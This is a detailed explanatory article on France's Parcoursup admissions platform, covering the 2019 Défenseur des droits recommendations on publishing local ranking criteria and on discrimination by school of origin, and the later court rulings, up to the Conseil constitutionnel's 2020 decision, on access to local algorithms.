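# The Défenseur des droits and Parcoursup: transparency and discrimination in French university admission algorithms

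## How Parcoursup ranks applicants and who may see the rules

Parcoursup has been France's national platform for applying to first-year higher education since 2018. Some 980,000 people registered on it in 2025, according to *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a report to the National Assembly (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026). Each university or school ranks its applicants, often with a spreadsheet and a set of weights, and the platform does not choose the students. The dispute is about whether applicants may see those weights and whether the ranking may depend on which secondary school they attend. In January 2019 France's independent rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2019), recommended publishing the rules and warned that sorting applicants by secondary school can amount to discrimination.

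### From a national lottery to local rankings

Anyone who passes the baccalauréat, the school-leaving examination, may in principle enrol in an ordinary university degree, the licence, which is an open-access programme. Selective programmes, such as technician courses, the classes that prepare students for the grandes écoles and many specialised schools, may reject applicants whose records are too weak. When an open-access programme has more applicants than places, some applicants cannot get a place, but legislators have never been willing to call this sorting "selection".

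Until 2017, a platform named Admission post-bac (APB) handled admissions. For selective programmes, it only recorded the institution's own ranking. For open-access programmes, a national algorithm ranked applicants by three criteria, in descending order of importance: home education district (académie), the programme's position in the applicant's list of preferences, and family situation. Random numbers decided the order of applicants who were still tied. This ranking did not use school marks, so a student with high marks could lose a place by lottery to one with low marks.

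The data protection authority, the CNIL, received a complaint about APB in November 2016 and inspected the system the following March. The CNIL's *Décision n°2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) gave the ministry three months to stop making admission decisions by machine alone. At the time, French law prohibited any decision with legal effects that rested solely on automated profiling. APB fell under the prohibition because universities had no control over the outcome and nobody reviewed a file when an applicant complained. The CNIL also objected to the secrecy. Applicants who asked why they had been rejected got a letter about limited capacity and the three statutory criteria, with no mention of an algorithm.

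Parliament replaced the whole procedure with the law of 8 March 2018 on student guidance and success (the loi ORE, or "2018 Act"). The Act moved the ranking for open-access programmes from the ministry to the institutions, where teachers would look at each applicant's record. This addressed the objection to automation and ended the lottery. But while APB had applied one set of criteria to every open-access programme in the country, Parcoursup had about 13,000 programmes in its first year, and each programme or small group of programmes had its own ranking procedure.

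### From application to offer

An applicant enters up to ten unranked choices, and each programme sees only the application addressed to it. The file contains marks and school reports from the last two years of secondary school, an assessment form that the school fills in (the *Fiche Avenir*), and usually a statement of the applicant's plans. The platform normally withholds the applicant's name, home address and age, but it does pass on the name of the school.

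The assessment form turns school staff's opinions into something a programme can count. According to Parcoursup's guidance for schools (2026), the form teacher comments on the applicant's working method, autonomy, capacity to get involved, and commitments in or out of school. The head teacher then gives an opinion on the applicant's ability to succeed in each programme requested and indicates the level of the class. Subject teachers may add remarks. Applicants can check whether staff have filled in the form, but they cannot read it until offers open (2 June in 2026).

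The file then goes to the review commission (*commission d'examen des vœux*), the teaching staff who examine and rank the applications to a programme. The head of the institution decides who sits on it. The commission sets its own detailed criteria and methods within the programme's general criteria. Since a decree of March 2019, the programme must show these general criteria on Parcoursup before applicants choose. For an oversubscribed open-access programme, the 2018 Act also sets the test, which is how well the applicant's plans, previous learning and skills fit the programme's characteristics.

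Commissions have little time to rank applicants. In 2026 they received the files on 7 April and had to return their rankings by 20 May, according to *Newsletter DRAIOSUP* (2026), a bulletin from the regional guidance office DRAIO des Hauts-de-France. An oversubscribed open-access programme must rank every applicant, even those with little chance of a place. Courbon and Gumbs give the example of the law degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, with more than 19,000 applicants for 745 places. They also calculate that a preparatory class in Bordeaux, which received 2,935 applications in 2018, would have needed 489 hours to spend ten minutes on each. At the same pace, the Paris law degree would need more than 3,100 hours.

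Most large commissions start from a pre-ranking, a provisional order that software calculates from marks and weights. The commission is then supposed to examine the files, settle ties and correct the order where the calculation is unfair to an applicant. *Rapport au parlement du Comité Ethique et Scientifique de Parcoursup*, by Lenoir, Berry and colleagues, described one or two rapporteurs assigned to each file, with a step to harmonise their assessments. The report came from the platform's ethics committee, an independent body that reports to Parliament each year.

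For open-access programmes, the commission only makes proposals, and the president or director of the institution decides. Selective programmes can accept applicants, reject them or put them on a waiting list. Open-access programmes cannot reject applicants, but can accept them outright, accept them if they take a remedial course (the "yes, if" answer), or put them on a waiting list, where many stay until the procedure closes.

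The commission's ranking then goes back to the ministry, whose national algorithm combines it with quotas to set the order in which offers go out. Lenoir and colleagues call the commission's ranking the "pedagogical" ranking and the algorithm's the "call" ranking. The rector, the state's head of education in each district, sets a minimum percentage of scholarship holders and, for open-access programmes only, a maximum percentage of applicants from outside the area. If the commission's list does not meet these quotas, the algorithm moves scholarship holders and local applicants up.

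Quotas can greatly change an applicant's place on the call list. *Rapport au parlement* (Falque-Pierrotin, Berry and colleagues, 2020), the ethics committee's second report, gives the example of a programme with a 20% minimum for scholarship holders and a 5% maximum for applicants from outside the area. The first hundred places on the call list then include twenty scholarship holders. If five of them live outside the area, they fill the entire allowance for outsiders, and an outsider without a scholarship whom the commission ranked first can fall below hundredth place. The law refers only to percentages "retained", so the ministry's programmers had to decide what that meant. They chose to build the list once, without adjusting it when people withdrew, and to round so that every quota was always met or exceeded. This rounding put a scholarship holder at the top of every call list.

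### Inside the spreadsheet

The higher education ministry (MESRI) offers commissions an optional decision-support tool, essentially a spreadsheet with applicants in the rows and criteria in the columns. Staff learned to use it in March 2018 from the ministry's slides, *L’examen des dossiers dans Parcoursup avec l’outil d’aide à la commission d’examen* (2018), which use a chemistry degree as the example.

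The chemistry commission first calculates three averages from applicants' marks, one each for science subjects, subjects that require written argument, and the French examination that pupils sit a year early. It chooses the subjects and their coefficients, and can do so separately for each type of baccalauréat. The calculation leaves out missing marks and their coefficients. The commission then converts the school's assessment form into a number by giving each possible answer a value between 0 and 20 and each heading a weight. Members read the applicants' statements and enter marks for them. Finally, the tool uses another set of coefficients to combine all these elements into one mark, and sorts the applicants by it.

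Foreign applicants and people changing course may have no comparable marks, so the commission enters a final mark for them by hand. It can also adjust an individual result. Falque-Pierrotin and colleagues report that one column is compulsory, for a qualitative mark awarded after reading the file. They add that existing marks can only be raised by hand, and that the tool keeps a short comment recording each change. These safeguards apply only to programmes that use the tool. About half of programmes used it in 2019, up from 23.4% in 2018. Others use their own methods. Sports science departments, for instance, found the ministry's version a poor fit and built a more detailed spreadsheet.

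An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Applicants A, B and C apply to the same programme. A attends a school in Paris, B one in Seine-Saint-Denis, the poorer department to the north-east, and C one in the Versailles area. All marks are out of 20. The first score weights school marks at 60% and the other two elements at 20% each. The second weights them at 80%, 10% and 10%.

| Applicant | School marks | School form | Qualitative mark | Score at 60/20/20 | Score at 80/10/10 |
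|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Paris) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
| B (Seine-Saint-Denis) | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| C (Versailles area) | 13 | 16 | 15 | 14.0 | 13.5 |

B comes first under both weightings. If there are two places, the other goes to C under the first weighting and to A under the second, even though everyone's marks are the same. All three could have known in advance that the programme looks at marks, the school's form and the file as a whole. But C could not have judged from that whether applying was worth one of ten choices, and A could not use it to check the result afterwards.

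People usually call such a set of weights a "local algorithm", a term the ethics committee dislikes. Lenoir and colleagues preferred "local procedures" because steps without any automatic processing also count. A year later, Falque-Pierrotin and colleagues called the expression inappropriate, because juries have long used spreadsheets and the law requires an individual look at each file. The technology is indeed simple, but an algorithm does not need to be complex or even run on a computer. Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the official commentary on a later ruling, cites a dictionary definition that covers any set of operating rules for solving a stated problem. A weighted average followed by a sort meets that definition. The committee thought openness required telling applicants the spreadsheets' column headings and any weights.

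### Who may see what

French law generally gives people fairly broad access to information about public algorithms. Article L. 311-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration gives anyone the right to request and obtain documents that an administration holds, and since 2016 the code has expressly counted source code among them. Under Article L. 311-3-1, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must tell the person concerned and, on request, give that person the rules and the main features of their application. A companion regulation specifies that this includes the parameters and their weighting in the person's own case. Even without a request, Article L. 312-1-3 requires administrations above a certain size to publish online the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions. All three articles make exceptions for secrets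 protected by law.

The national algorithm falls under these rules, and the ministry published it on 21 May 2018, the day before the first offers went out. Jacques Grosperrin, the senator who was rapporteur for the bill, had predicted that publishing it would be of very limited interest. The central code does not show why one applicant ranks above another, because the commissions decide that.

Parliament wrote an exception for local algorithms in the last paragraph of article L. 612-3, I of the Education Code (here "the admissions exception"). Under it, the duties in L. 311-3-1 and L. 312-1-3 count as fulfilled so long as applicants know that they can ask for information on the criteria and methods used to examine their application, and for the educational reasons for the decision. They can ask only after the decision, and a rejected applicant has one month to do so. The exception does not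 mention L. 311-1, the general right to documents, and the student union UNEF later went to court over that omission.

The text's stated reason is to protect the secrecy of the teaching staff's deliberations. The government took the idea from a 2016 ruling by the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which held that the independence of examination juries covers the papers they draw up beforehand as well as their discussions. Lenoir and colleagues supply the best practical case for secrecy. It shields a commission from pressure, and a degree where 20 or 30% of the files are unusual may need room to judge them afresh each year. Announcing weights in advance could remove that room. Two legal scholars quoted in the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, Alexandre Lallet and Pearl Nguyen Duy, were unconvinced by the 2016 ruling. They could not see how releasing a jury's criteria after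 the results would damage its independence, and they worried about candidates who lack the contacts to learn the criteria informally.

Senators also had doubts. Stéphane Piednoir complained that the reform was replacing a much-criticised but at least national algorithm with rather opaque local ones. Grosperrin tabled an amendment to make institutions disclose the characteristics of their algorithms. He withdrew it after the minister, Frédérique Vidal, said the government's text already met his request, although that text does not require this disclosure. A few weeks later the Senate used a data protection bill to remove the exception, and the National Assembly restored it.

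### What the Défenseur can do

The Défenseur draws its authority from article 71-1 of the Constitution and an organic law of March 2011. Any person or organisation can complain to it if they believe a public service has infringed their rights or that they have suffered discrimination. It can also open a case on its own initiative, as it did over support for disabled applicants on Parcoursup. It investigates by questioning ministers and institutions, then issues recommendations and can ask the recipients to report what they have done in response by a set date.

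The Défenseur des droits cannot annul a ranking or any other decision, and because the admissions exception was set by an Act of Parliament, the institution could only try to persuade others to change it. It therefore addressed its January 2019 decision to Vidal, the minister who had defended the exception in the Senate, and gave her two months to report what she had done in response.

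## What the Défenseur des droits found and recommended in 2019

The complaints behind the decision came from Pierre Ouzoulias, a senator for Hauts-de-Seine, Stéphane Troussel, president of the departmental council of Seine-Saint-Denis, and a group of eight organisations. The group included a union of secondary pupils, several unions of university staff, a lawyers' union, the parents' federation FCPE and UNEF. It filed its complaint on 20 July 2018, according to UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2019), a joint press statement.

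The complainants believed that the most popular programmes had sorted thousands of applications using automated procedures with undisclosed weights, sometimes without a commission member reading the file. They also feared that this secrecy allowed commissions to mark applicants down because of where they lived or their social situation.

### An inquiry by letter

Jacques Toubon, then the Défenseur des droits, wrote to Vidal in July and October 2018 and received her answer on 29 October. He also wrote to Noëlle Lenoir, chair of the ethics committee, and Gilles Roussel, head of the conference of university presidents, who both replied by early September. On 8 November he asked eight institutions in the Paris education district how they had selected applicants, and only four answered. He also had replies that universities had sent to Ouzoulias and UNEF. He signed the decision on 18 January 2019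 and published it three days later. It covers only the 2018 round.

The Défenseur des droits found no fully automated procedure, but added that most of the universities it asked had not supplied the details. One Paris university said it had used an algorithm to make the commissions' work easier. The ministry and the institutions insisted that such tools only produced a pre-ranking and that the commissions made the decisions.

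The finding means that the replies did not contradict this account. It does not rule out automation across some 13,000 programmes, because Toubon relied on what institutions chose to tell him, and an institution that had made its decisions by spreadsheet alone had little reason to reply. The CNIL, by contrast, had inspected APB itself. "Fully automated" is also a narrow description, which would not cover a commission that read only the files near the cut-off and accepted the software's order for everyone else. SNESUP (2019), a university teachers' union and one of the complainants, stressed the missing replies and said that the Défenseur could not, as things stood, certify whether such procedures had existed.

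### What applicants could see before choosing

In 2018 applicants could read each programme's *attendus*, the knowledge and skills it expected of new students. The ministry set a national list for each type of degree, and programmes could add local expectations, though some added little or nothing. The Défenseur gave two law degrees in Paris as examples. The first had one local expectation, a strong recommendation to have followed the general stream at school. It stated that it considered marks from the last two years, notably in French, philosophy, history and geography, English and mathematics. The second had no local expectations. Its commissions "could" consider the applicant's plans, motivation, marks, the school's opinion or any other qualitative element.

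An applicant reading these entries could not tell whether mathematics counted as much as French, or whether motivation counted at all. Yet the ministry had told institutions in December 2017 that every programme must state what it took into account, for transparency and legal certainty. Toubon asked Vidal to remind the heads of institutions of this requirement and make sure they defined their local expectations precisely.

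When applicants made their choices, they did not know the order in which a commission considered its criteria or how much each one counted, and better descriptions would still have left out the weights.

Vidal defended the arrangement, pointing out that no commission had to use an algorithm and that those that did still had to meet their record-keeping duties under data protection law. She called the right to ask for the criteria and the reasons a real advance on APB, and maintained that giving the information afterwards complied with French and European data protection rules. In her view, the 2018 Act balanced transparency against the minimum secrecy commissions needed to stay independent.

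She also warned that removing this secrecy would reduce human involvement and encourage automated decisions. The decision does not explain her reasoning in detail, but presumably a commission that had published its weights would risk a complaint whenever it departed from them for an unusual applicant. Its safest course would be to apply the formula to everyone.

Toubon answered by distinguishing a jury's rules from its judgments. Secrecy protects the commission's opinion of each applicant, and publishing the criteria and how the commission applies them does not disclose that opinion. In the invented example, a programme could announce that school marks count for 60% of the score and the other two elements for 20% each without revealing that C had received 15 for the qualitative mark, or why.

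This is a good answer to the claim that publication would expose deliberations. His answer on automation was much less developed, a single sentence saying that transparency does not prevent commissions from examining each application individually. This is true for a commission that publishes its weights and then corrects the result by hand, as the ministry's tool allows. Sports science offered some practical support, since its deans had proposed a national grid that quantified the criteria, and most departments adopted and published it.

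Toubon did not discuss the harder case of a commission that wants to set its weights after seeing the year's applicants. He also did not address the 2016 Conseil d'État ruling on juries' preparatory papers, a category that could well include a sheet of weights.

Toubon recommended that, before the admission process began, the minister publish all information about how local commissions process and assess applications, including by algorithm. Applicants could then choose "en toute connaissance de cause" (in full knowledge of the facts). This recommendation went well beyond the admissions exception, which gave an applicant information about one application after the result. He therefore asked for changes to legislation as well as regulations.

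The ethics committee had been more cautious in a report published two days before he signed. According to AEF info's *Le Comité éthique et scientifique invite à réfléchir au redressement des notes* (2019), the committee accepted that the local spreadsheets themselves were not open to disclosure.

### School of origin and the 2008 law

The complainants' second concern was that commissions weighted applications by secondary school, which would favour prestigious schools over those in poor areas. France's anti-discrimination statute, *Loi n° 2008-496 du 27 mai 2008*, prohibits treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on any of the grounds it lists. These include place of residence and vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation, but not the school a person attends.

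The statute also covers indirect discrimination, where a criterion looks neutral but is likely to put some people at a particular disadvantage on one of the listed grounds. Both direct and indirect discrimination are illegal in education. A difference in treatment by residence can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and the means are necessary and appropriate. The statute does not allow that defence for differences based on ethnic origin or surname. It allows measures that favour residents of certain areas to promote equal treatment, so a bonus for applicants from Seine-Saint-Denis would be easier to defend than one for applicants from Paris.

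To apply this law to Parcoursup, the Défenseur had to link an applicant's school to their place of residence. Toubon accepted that "place of residence" means a person's address and does not directly cover the location of a school, but the education authorities generally assign pupils to a general or technological lycée according to where they live. Ranking applicants by school can therefore amount to ranking them by home area, even if the commission never looks at their addresses. Toubon acknowledged that the link is weaker for pupils with an exemption from their catchment area and for those at vocational lycées. He did not mention private schools, where the link is also weaker because they recruit outside the catchment system.

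Vidal told him that the ministry had not identified any university programme that used school of origin as a "systematic" criterion, and that its decision-support tool did not permit this. According to AEF info, however, the ethics committee noted that although the tool had no column for a school's real or supposed level, institutions could add one. The committee also reported that selective programmes had long adjusted marks by school. The ministry had asked open-access programmes not to do so, although the 2018 Act did not forbid it. Vidal's assurance about university programmes did not cover preparatory classes, which are taught in lycées.

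She did mention one Paris university that used school of origin in its own tool. According to her, the university wanted to avoid penalising pupils from certain Paris lycées that had a reputation for particularly severe marking. She said it did not do this systematically or exclude groups of schools from a given area.

This defence is partly convincing. If one school gives 12 for work that would earn 15 elsewhere, comparing raw marks is unfair to its pupils, and correcting for the difference could count as a legitimate aim under the 2008 law. But the correction would have to be based on evidence of how each school marks, and Vidal cited only reputation in her reply. It would also have to help pupils from schools that mark severely in Seine-Saint-Denis as much as those in Paris. Toubon took note of the explanation without assessing it against the law.

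A Paris university also admitted that some of its commissions had used a fixed setting that favoured every lycée in Paris. They had misunderstood information from the authorities and thought they had to enforce the limit on applicants from outside the area themselves. The national algorithm applies that limit after the commissions have finished, so an applicant from outside Paris could lose places twice, first in the commission's ranking and then through the quota. The decision does not name the university or make clear whether it was the one that adjusted for severe marking.

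Suppose the commission in the invented example uses the 60/20/20 weighting and adds one point to the score of every applicant from a Paris school.

| Applicant | Score before | Bonus | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Paris) | 13.8 | 1 | 14.8 | 3 | 1 |
| B (Seine-Saint-Denis) | 14.6 | 0 | 14.6 | 1 | 2 |
| C (Versailles area) | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 | 2 | 3 |

A moves from last to first although nothing in A's file has changed. If there are two places, C loses one to A. If there is only one, B loses it to A, despite having the best school marks of the three. Because school marks make up 60% of the score, the bonus is equivalent to raising A's school average from 14 to almost 15.7. To justify it by severe marking, the commission would have to show that teachers at A's school give marks about 1.7 points lower than teachers at the other schools. Giving the bonus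 to all Paris schools means assuming that every one of them marks this severely.

Applicants would find it hard to challenge such a bonus. Under the 2008 law, a person who brings a discrimination case before a civil or administrative court must first present facts that suggest discrimination. The institution must then prove that it had objective reasons unrelated to discrimination. An applicant who cannot see the settings in a spreadsheet may be unable to present those initial facts. The complainants had argued that the lack of transparency could allow discriminatory choices.

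### A conditional warning

Toubon wrote that using the school of origin to favour or disadvantage applicants according to the school's location "peut être assimilé à une pratique discriminatoire" (can be regarded as a discriminatory practice), "s'il aboutit à exclure des candidats sur ce fondement" (if it results in excluding applicants on that basis). He did not declare all use of the school of origin illegal. This warning follows the five formal recommendations and is not one of them.

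The condition is stricter than the statute's definition of indirect discrimination, which requires only a particular disadvantage. Toubon also did not explain what counts as exclusion. In the example, an open-access programme could not reject C but would put C on a waiting list. If C never received an offer, the result would be the same as a rejection, but the programme could say it had excluded nobody.

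Elsewhere in the decision he said more categorically that a commission could never use school of origin, even as a secondary criterion, to reject applicants because their schools were considered less prestigious. He left open whether commissions should be barred from considering the school at all. Vidal had proposed studying whether to make applications anonymous, and he asked that the study examine such a ban. He added that any anonymisation must cover the applicant's place of residence.

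Some press coverage missed these distinctions. *Le Défenseur des droits demande la communication des algorithmes locaux*, on the education news site Café pédagogique, reported that Toubon "interdit" (forbids) the use of school of origin to sort applicants. He had no power to forbid it. AEF info's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information* (2019) correctly reported that he wanted the question of a ban examined.

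The Défenseur des droits later simplified its position. In a summary of its reform proposals, *L'accès aux formations du supérieur* (2023), it recommended hiding the school of origin and wrote that taking it into account could be discriminatory, without the condition about exclusion. By November 2026 it was asking for the criterion to be removed, according to LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026).

### Mobility, scholarships and vocational students

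The other three recommendations concerned who was getting places. The Paris region has three education districts, Paris, Versailles and Créteil (which includes Seine-Saint-Denis). The complainants pointed to Paris degrees where the rector had limited applicants from outside the area to 1%, which shut out almost all of them. Vidal replied that under APB, applicants from outside the district had no real chance of getting into oversubscribed programmes, and that the rectors had been cautious in the first year to avoid destabilising suburban universities.

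According to her figures, as the Défenseur reported them, 6,199 more pupils from Créteil received at least one offer in Paris than in 2017, a rise of 64.8%, as did 8,433 more from Versailles, a rise of 63.4%. But the number of Créteil applicants who accepted a Paris offer fell by 0.4%. Part of the rise in offers probably came from the new procedure, since Parcoursup can send an applicant several offers, while APB worked down a ranked list and made one at a time. Toubon concluded that obstacles remained and asked the ministry to find out why acceptances had stalled.

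By then, Vidal had decided to treat the whole region as one area for open-access degrees. Toubon cautiously welcomed this, but he wanted student housing, transport and financial help to go with it, and warned against drawing the best students away from less prestigious universities.

Minimum quotas for scholarship holders also varied widely. By the complainants' figures, they averaged 14% in Créteil and 7% in Paris. Some sought-after Paris law degrees had a minimum of about 2%, which gives the national algorithm almost nothing to correct. A low minimum did not always mean few scholarship holders, who made up as much as 32% of students in some Paris law degrees. Nationally, the number of scholarship holders who accepted an offer in the main phase rose by 21%. Toubon asked for consistent quotas across the country that covered every programme on the platform and reflected the number of scholarship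 holders applying.

Students from the technological and vocational streams did worse than those from the general stream, and many of them came from low-income families.

| Baccalauréat stream | At least one offer | Only refusals | Withdrew from Parcoursup |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 98% | 0.8% | 14.5% |
| Technological | 92% | 4.7% | 20.1% |
| Vocational | 86% | 10.8% | 27.0% |

Most of those who withdrew had received an offer. In the vocational stream, 27% of candidates withdrew in total, and 23.6% withdrew after receiving an offer. Some students will have gone to programmes outside Parcoursup, so the withdrawals alone do not show that the procedure failed them. The gap in refusals is harder to explain this way. Toubon recommended a thorough study of how these students were placed and measures to improve their access to the programmes they wanted.

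### Disabled applicants

A month earlier, in decision 2018-323 of 21 December 2018, the Défenseur des droits (2018) had examined how Parcoursup treated disabled applicants. Before the reform, only five of the thirty education districts offered them specific support, and some, including Paris, gave them priority for suitable places. Paris ended its priority scheme in January 2018. The ministry's instruction setting up support teams in every district did not appear until 28 March, three days before applicants had to complete their files.

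In the meantime, applicants had to explain for themselves why they had spent four or five years in lycée, or why a term's marks were missing. They could do so in the free-text parts of the application, but some hesitated to mention a disability because they feared a commission would reject them for it.

The 2018 Act created a right to ask the rector to re-examine an application in exceptional circumstances. In 2018, 1,022 people used it and 980 of them, about 96%, received an offer. These figures also include people with health problems, top-level athletes and applicants with family responsibilities, so they do not give a success rate for disabled applicants. Vidal had promised a review of the scheme, but Toubon never received it. He objected that disabled applicants had to wait until the end of the procedure for this help, even though they might need extra time to find accessible housing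 and arrange support.

The Défenseur des droits asked the ministry to make the support teams work in practice, ensure that commissions did not penalise unusual school careers, and consider giving disabled applicants priority in each district before the procedure ended. According to the Défenseur, the ministry largely followed the first two recommendations but not the third.

Vidal first responded to the January decision in the National Assembly within days, when she answered a question titled *Parcoursup* from Hetzel, an opposition deputy. She said the matter of criteria was "derrière nous" (behind us) because they were all on the platform, while comparing the files remained a matter for the jury. Hetzel had also asked how she would stop commissions from rejecting applicants because of their school. She replied that the Paris region now counted as a single area. This changed the quotas but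 did not limit the settings in a commission's spreadsheet.

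## What the courts decided about access to local algorithms

Unlike the Défenseur des droits, an administrative court can order a university to hand over a document. UNEF (2019) recounted after its first court win that it had asked universities for their local algorithms in July 2018, six months before Toubon signed his decision. When it got no favourable answer, it turned to the document-access commission (CADA) and then to the administrative courts. According to UNEF's *Bataille contre la sélection* (2019), it approached every university in France.

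UNEF asked universities for copies of their algorithms under the general right to documents in article L. 311-1, which anyone can use. It was not applying for a place and did not ask universities to publish anything online. Its requests relied on a gap in the admissions exception, which does not mention that general right.

### CADA and the Guadeloupe court

CADA gives opinions on whether an administration must release a document. Its opinion of 10 January 2019 on the Université des Antilles is quoted at length in the official commentary of the Conseil constitutionnel. CADA took note of the exception "tout en le déplorant" (while deploring it) and concluded that UNEF had no right to the documents. It reasoned that Parliament, by creating a special right for applicants and blocking online publication, had necessarily excluded third parties. This inference is open to doubt, because an administration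 may well have to release a document on request even if it doesn't have to publish it.

CADA also encouraged universities to publish their procedures voluntarily. It added that applicants who asked must be able to learn, fully and effectively, the criteria, methods and reasons behind decisions on their applications, which could include information about parts of the algorithm.

Less than a month later, the Tribunal administratif de la Guadeloupe reached the opposite result in *Union nationale des étudiants de France (UNEF)* (2019), its judgment of 4 February. The university told the court that its commissions had relied on data processing whose settings they had chosen, but that this had not replaced their own appraisal of the applications. Judge Stéphane Wegner read the exception as covering only online publication and requests from people who had received a decision. UNEF's request fell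 into neither category, so L. 311-1 still applied.

Wegner then addressed secrecy, reasoning that releasing the documents would reveal the criteria the commissions used, and their weight and order, but not what a commission had thought of any applicant. Toubon had made the same distinction seventeen days earlier. The court ordered the university to hand over the algorithmic procedures and the source code within one month, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, and awarded UNEF €300 in costs.

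Under the judgment, a student union with no application at stake could obtain the source code, while a rejected applicant could obtain only information about their own application. The applicant could have asked a friend to request the code from the university. On this reading, the exception would have protected very little, which made the judgment vulnerable on appeal.

### The Conseil d'État closes the gap

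The university appealed, and on 12 June 2019 the Conseil d'État (2019, no. 427916) reversed the judgment. It agreed that the right of access to documents would normally cover local algorithms and their source code. But it held that Parliament had meant the exception to govern all access to these documents, and so to override L. 311-1 as well as the two articles the exception names. Only applicants may see documents about a local algorithm, and only to learn how the commission examined their own application. Since UNEF was not an applicant, the university could lawfully refuse its request.

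The court relied on the wording of the exception and on the parliamentary debates. The wording is weak support because of what it leaves out, and the debates were muddled. Vidal had told senators that the law already provided for publication of the algorithms. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, this may have left them unsure whether she meant the national algorithm or the local ones.

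The purpose of the exception supports the Conseil d'État's reading better than its wording does. When the government restored the exception in April 2018, it argued that removing it would weaken the role of the teaching staff's deliberations. An exception that restricted only applicants' access could hardly have prevented this. The Conseil d'État's reading is probably the better account of what Parliament intended, though it strains the wording of the law.

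The ruling allowed a university to keep its algorithm secret, but the university could still release it or put it online unless other legally protected secrets prevented it. According to AEF info's *une université peut ne pas communiquer à un tiers les règles* (2019), the court also noted that institutions now had to publish their general criteria.

The decision did not persuade everyone. Fressoz's satirical law journal column, *Le juge, Parcoursup et le Choixpeau magique* (2019), has Parcoursup discuss it with the Sorting Hat from the Harry Potter books. The Hat remarks that the great wizarding families have known its criteria for generations, a comic version of the problem of informal knowledge. AEF info's *la médiatrice recommande de publier les modalités de traitement des données personnelles* (2019) reported in early July that the national education mediator, Catherine Becchetti-Bizot,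 also recommended publishing the criteria, their order and their weight in the final decision. She cited the Guadeloupe judgment in support, although the Conseil d'État had by then overturned it.

### A constitutional question

The dispute continued in two other cases. The Université de Corse had refused UNEF's request on 15 November 2018, and the Université de La Réunion had not answered by its deadline a week later, which counts as a refusal. The courts in La Réunion and Bastia dismissed UNEF's challenges on 17 and 20 June 2019, within days of the Conseil d'État's ruling. UNEF could no longer win by arguing about what the exception meant, so it argued that the exception was unconstitutional.

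A party to a French court case can raise such an argument through a *question prioritaire de constitutionnalité* (QPC). The Conseil constitutionnel reviews whether statutes comply with the Constitution. The Conseil d'État refers a question to it only if the provision applies to the case, has not already passed review, and raises a new or serious question. The Conseil constitutionnel had examined much of the 2018 Act before it came into force, but had not ruled on this paragraph.

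In *Union nationale des étudiants de France*, its decision of 15 January 2020, the Conseil d'État found one of UNEF's arguments serious enough to refer. It also stated its reading of the exception more tightly than in June. Under that reading, applicants have access only if they ask, and only after the institution has decided on their application.

UNEF relied on two articles of the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789, which has constitutional force. Article 15 entitles society to ask any public official to account for their administration. Article 16 protects, among other things, the right to an effective remedy in court. UNEF argued that the exception hid the algorithms from applicants and third parties without good reason and left rejected applicants without the material they needed to bring a case.

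The Conseil constitutionnel heard the case on 10 March 2020. In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020), it began by holding that article 15 guarantees a right of access to administrative documents. It had recognised such a right in 2017, but only for public archives. The official commentary calls the extension unsurprising, since it would be paradoxical if the administration had to account for its past actions but not its present ones.

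This part of the decision applies well beyond Parcoursup. Parliament can still restrict access to documents, but it must now justify the restriction by a constitutional requirement or a reason of general interest, and the restriction must not be disproportionate to its aim.

The judges then held that the aim of the admissions exception was in the general interest. Citing the parliamentary record, they said the legislature had considered that, when a commission uses an algorithm, setting the criteria and methods is inseparable from assessing each application. They said it had restricted access to protect the independence of the teaching staff and the authority of their decisions. The judges did not examine whether Parliament's view about inseparability was correct.

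Most of the remaining reasoning concerns whether the safeguards around the exception make it proportionate. The judges first noted that institutions choose whether to use an algorithm, and that if they do, the commission and then the head of the institution must still assess the merits of each application. The Conseil constitutionnel's commentary contrasts this with fully automated decisions. In June 2018, the Conseil had ruled that an authority may not base an individual decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing certain legally protected secrets. A commission that simply adopted its spreadsheet's ranking would therefore undermine the legal basis for keeping the spreadsheet secret.

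The judges took this safeguard from the statute and did not check how it worked in practice. The commentary records that two months earlier the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, had found that the commissions' work was increasingly automated. The Cour had also found that programmes' published expectations did not always match the settings their commissions finally chose.

The other safeguards concerned access to information. Before choosing, applicants can see each programme's expectations and general criteria. These are not confidential, so third parties can request them under the ordinary rules. After a refusal, an applicant can ask for the order and weight of the general criteria and any details the commission added. The answer may also include the criteria an algorithm used. In the invented example, C could learn after missing out on a place that school marks had counted for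 60%.

The judges addressed UNEF's argument about effective remedies in only a few lines. They said that an applicant can go to court over a refused place or a refused document, and that restricting access to some documents about algorithms does not make that remedy ineffective. This reasoning offers little to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Such an applicant is entitled to know how the commission examined their own file, but if the commission gave other applicants an extra point for attending a school in Paris, that information might not reveal it.

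### The duty to publish afterwards

Only applicants had a right to information after a decision. Unions, parents, teachers and researchers could see the general criteria announced beforehand, but could not find out which criteria the commissions had actually applied. In paragraph 17 of its decision, the Conseil constitutionnel held that excluding third parties completely, even after the admission round was over, would be excessive.

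It dealt with this by attaching a binding interpretation (*réserve d'interprétation*) to the exception. The text stays in force, but it complies with the Constitution only if institutions and courts read it as the judges specify. Once the national procedure has ended, each institution must publish the criteria it used to examine applications and, where relevant, the extent to which it used algorithms, while respecting applicants' privacy. Institutions can do this in a report but are not required to, although the English translation makes a report sound compulsory. The French text says "le cas échéant sous la forme d'un rapport" (where appropriate in the form of a report).

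The duty to publish is narrower than the applicant's own right. The judges said that a refused applicant can obtain the order and weight of the criteria, but paragraph 17 mentions only the criteria and the extent to which an algorithm was involved. On this wording, a university could list "school marks, school form, qualitative assessment", add that it had used a spreadsheet for a pre-ranking, and publish no weights. It would still have to list every criterion its commissions had applied, including school of origin if a commission had used it. Whether such a criterion is discriminatory was not at issue in any of these cases, and no court ruled on it.

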